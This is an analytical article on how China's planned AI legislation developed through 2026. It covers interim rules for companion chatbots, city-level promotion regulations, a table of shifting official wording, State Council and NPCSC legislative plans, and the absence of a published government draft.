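Interim measures on human-like AI interaction services took effect in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). These services include companion chatbots, which imitate a human personality and engage the user emotionally. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had published a draft in December 2025. It would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide.

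AI companies are still supervised without a general law. In July 2026 the regulator reported that, in the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI, it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal information, as Merits & Tree noted. But agencies can't create a new licence through departmental rules, and the fines they can set in those rules are fairly small. The permit system in the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' draft would therefore need a higher-ranking instrument.

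Cities have also been legislating. Xiamen and Hangzhou released draft AI regulations for comment in July 2026, following Shenzhen and Shanghai, which passed theirs in 2022. All four regulations have "promotion" (促进) in their titles and are mainly meant to help the local industry. They apply only locally and can't settle national questions such as whether developers may train models on copyrighted works.

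### From research to "comprehensive legislation"

What officials said about AI legislation varied over the year:

| Date (2026) | Source of the statement | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | NPCSC work report | 加强人工智能等领域立法研究, "strengthen legislative research in AI and other fields" |
| 12 March | He Rong, Minister of Justice | 加快研究人工智能等领域立法, "speed up research on legislation in AI and other fields" |
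| 11 May | State Council plan | 加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法, "speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI" |
| 11 May | NPCSC plan | 人工智能健康发展等方面的立法项目, "legislative projects on the healthy development of AI" and similar matters |
| 27 May | Wu Zeng, Vice Minister of Justice | 加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法, "speed up research on and advance comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI" |
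| 31 July | Jiang Yi, National Development and Reform Commission | 加快人工智能法的立法进程, "speed up the legislative process for the AI law" |
| 3 November | Wang Ruomeng, National Development and Reform Commission | 加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法, "speed up foundational and comprehensive AI legislation" |

The two March statements promised only research. In the work report, Zhao first listed the laws that the NPCSC intended to make or revise and then turned to AI in a separate sentence, as he had done in 2025. The 2025 report had named five other emerging fields alongside AI, while the 2026 report named only AI. AI had therefore become more prominent but was no closer to being a bill. Xu Anbiao, a member of the NPCSC, told 环球时报 (2026), the Chinese-language Global Times, that AI legislation was a problem for the whole world and had to balance regulation with protection.

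Xinhua reported that the minister, He Rong, said China would introduce regulations on airspace management that year and speed up research on AI legislation. Two months later, the State Council listed the airspace regulations only as being in preparation. A minister's promise about a named regulation can therefore be more optimistic than the plan that follows, which is a reason to be careful with looser promises about AI.

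The State Council's 2025 plan called for advancing "legislative work" on the healthy development of AI. Its 2026 plan, released on 11 May, calls for the government to "speed up" (加快) that legislation and describes it as "comprehensive" (综合性). The addition of "comprehensive" matters more, because the 2025 wording could have meant only a series of narrow rules. The 2026 plan calls for legislation of general scope but still doesn't specify whether this should be one law, several laws or an administrative regulation.

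In the same passage, which Legal Daily quotes, the State Council also called for faster work on narrower legislation alongside comprehensive legislation. This would cover the regulation of important uses and the "common elements" (共性要素) of AI, which include data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity and supply-chain security. The approach is close to what Wang Hongyu described in 2024, although Wang wanted to start with existing law and narrow measures, while the State Council did not say which should come first.

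None of this led to a bill or regulation with AI in its title, according to China IP Law Update's translation of the annex. The annex lists 14 scheduled bills, 28 preparatory bills, 24 regulations to be issued or revised during the year, and about 50 more regulations in preparation. The passage on AI also gives no drafter or date, whereas the annex names the agencies responsible for each scheduled bill and each of the 24 regulations.

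Some of the narrower projects have titles, though the titles don't mention AI. The revision of the rules on internet information services was only in preparation in 2025 but is now among the 24 regulations planned for 2026. The Cyberspace Administration and two ministries are drafting it. A regulation on cybersecurity protection levels stayed in preparation, and the State Council scheduled one on the security of industrial and supply chains. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) also highlights the Road Traffic Safety Law and a planned revision of the regulations that implement the Copyright Law. The State Council did not link any of these projects to its passage on AI, and some may have little to do with it. Several cover subjects that the passage mentions, but no title corresponds to the comprehensive legislation.

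The Finance Law, which also began as an untitled subject, suggests how slowly such a project can move. The NPCSC had scheduled its first review for 2025, but in 2026 it was again among the bills awaiting one. It slipped by a year even though it had a title, a place on the schedule and four named drafting agencies, none of which AI legislation had in May 2026.

The NPCSC released its own 2026 plan on the same day and did not change its wording on AI. The plan lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for first review. Its preparatory list contains another 22 titled bills and four subjects without titles: the fiscal and tax system, support for agriculture, online violence, and the healthy development of AI. Online violence replaced the broader "unlawful online conduct" in the 2025 plan, and agriculture was new. The instruction to research and draft was the same for the third year running.

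The State Council's wording had been vaguer than the NPCSC's in 2025. It was now more ambitious, but only the NPCSC had AI on a list.

As before, both plans leave room for unlisted bills. The NPCSC's 2026 plan allows for laws needed to develop "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力), the Party's term for growth based on advanced technology. An AI bill would fit that description, but so would many others.

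At the end of May, Vice Minister Wu Zeng repeated the State Council's wording but added "research on" (研究), promising to speed up both research on comprehensive legislation and its advancement, according to CCTV News. One extra word in a spoken statement is weak evidence, but it fits a project on which basic questions were still open. In the same speech, Wu promised an actual regulation on the unified national market, which the State Council had scheduled for that year.

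### An "AI law" in July, "foundational" legislation in November

The old title returned to official language on 31 July 2026. Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, told a regular press conference that China would speed up the legislative process for the AI law. Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) lists this promise after his plans for research, practical applications and the wider AI industry. National statutes are called 法 in Chinese, while administrative regulations usually have other names, such as 条例, so Jiang's words, taken literally, refer to a law for the legislature to pass.

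The exact words come from press reports rather than an official transcript, and the reports differ. A longer account by the financial news service Zhitongcaijing (2026) also reports that Jiang promised faster work on an AI law, along with improvements in the "key institutional frameworks". The technology site ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) puts the law's name in Chinese title marks (《》) in the headline, but the article's text does not mention the law. MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026) uses "AI law" in its headline and the more general "artificial intelligence legislation" in the text.

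Jiang very likely used the words "AI law", but that does not show that a bill with that title had made progress. The title marks in ITHome's headline do not show it either, because Jiang was speaking and an editor had to add them. Jiang did not give a drafter, date or stage of drafting. He may have used "AI law" as shorthand for the State Council's much longer phrase about comprehensive legislation, without meaning to announce anything new.

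The Commission's next statement makes this more likely. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, promised faster work on "foundational and comprehensive" (基础性综合性) AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Much of the statement closely follows the State Council's May plan, including the promise of separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. In Caixin's account, Wang did not use the title "AI law".

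The word "foundational" was new. Wang Ruomeng said the legislation would build the "four beams and eight pillars" (四梁八柱) of China's AI rules, a common expression for the main structure of a system. This most naturally means a framework law with more detailed legislation under it, similar to the top-level framework that Dai Xin recommended in Legal Daily. It could also mean a group of several laws, and Wang Ruomeng did not say how many there would be.

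Wang Ruomeng also said that the government would first sum up its experience of governing AI systematically. That is compatible with Zhi's argument for making narrower rules before a unified law, but it would be an odd thing to announce if a complete bill were close to submission. The Commission is responsible for drafting three of the 14 scheduled bills in the 2026 plan, alone or with others, so it is familiar with scheduled bills, but neither of its spokespeople described the AI law as one.

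The Commission also did not claim to have taken over the drafting from the Ministry of Science and Technology. Its promises, like the justice ministry's, are weak evidence that responsibility for the drafting has moved.

### Is there an official draft?

On 16 October 2026 Caixin published an article on Zhejiang University's proposed AI law, which the headline called a 建议稿, or suggested draft. Like the two earlier academic texts, it is not a government bill. It appeared two weeks before the Commission's November statement, but the timing alone does not show that the two are connected.

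The government has still published no draft of its own. Caixin wrote on 4 November that China had no dedicated national AI legislation. The NPCSC had opened a session two days earlier, and the headline of Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京举行* (2026) listed a law on public-interest litigation by prosecutors and a revision of the Water Law. Caixin's article was about new developments in AI legislation, so it would almost certainly have mentioned an AI bill if that session had been considering one, but it mentioned only the officials' promises. An unpublished text may well exist, since the science ministry had a framework draft two years earlier, but there is no public sign that the State Council has approved one.

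The NPCSC had not published its 2027 legislative plan by early December 2026, which is normal. Its leadership approved each of the last three annual plans in principle the previous December and revised it the following April. On that timetable, the 2027 plan would not become public until spring 2027.
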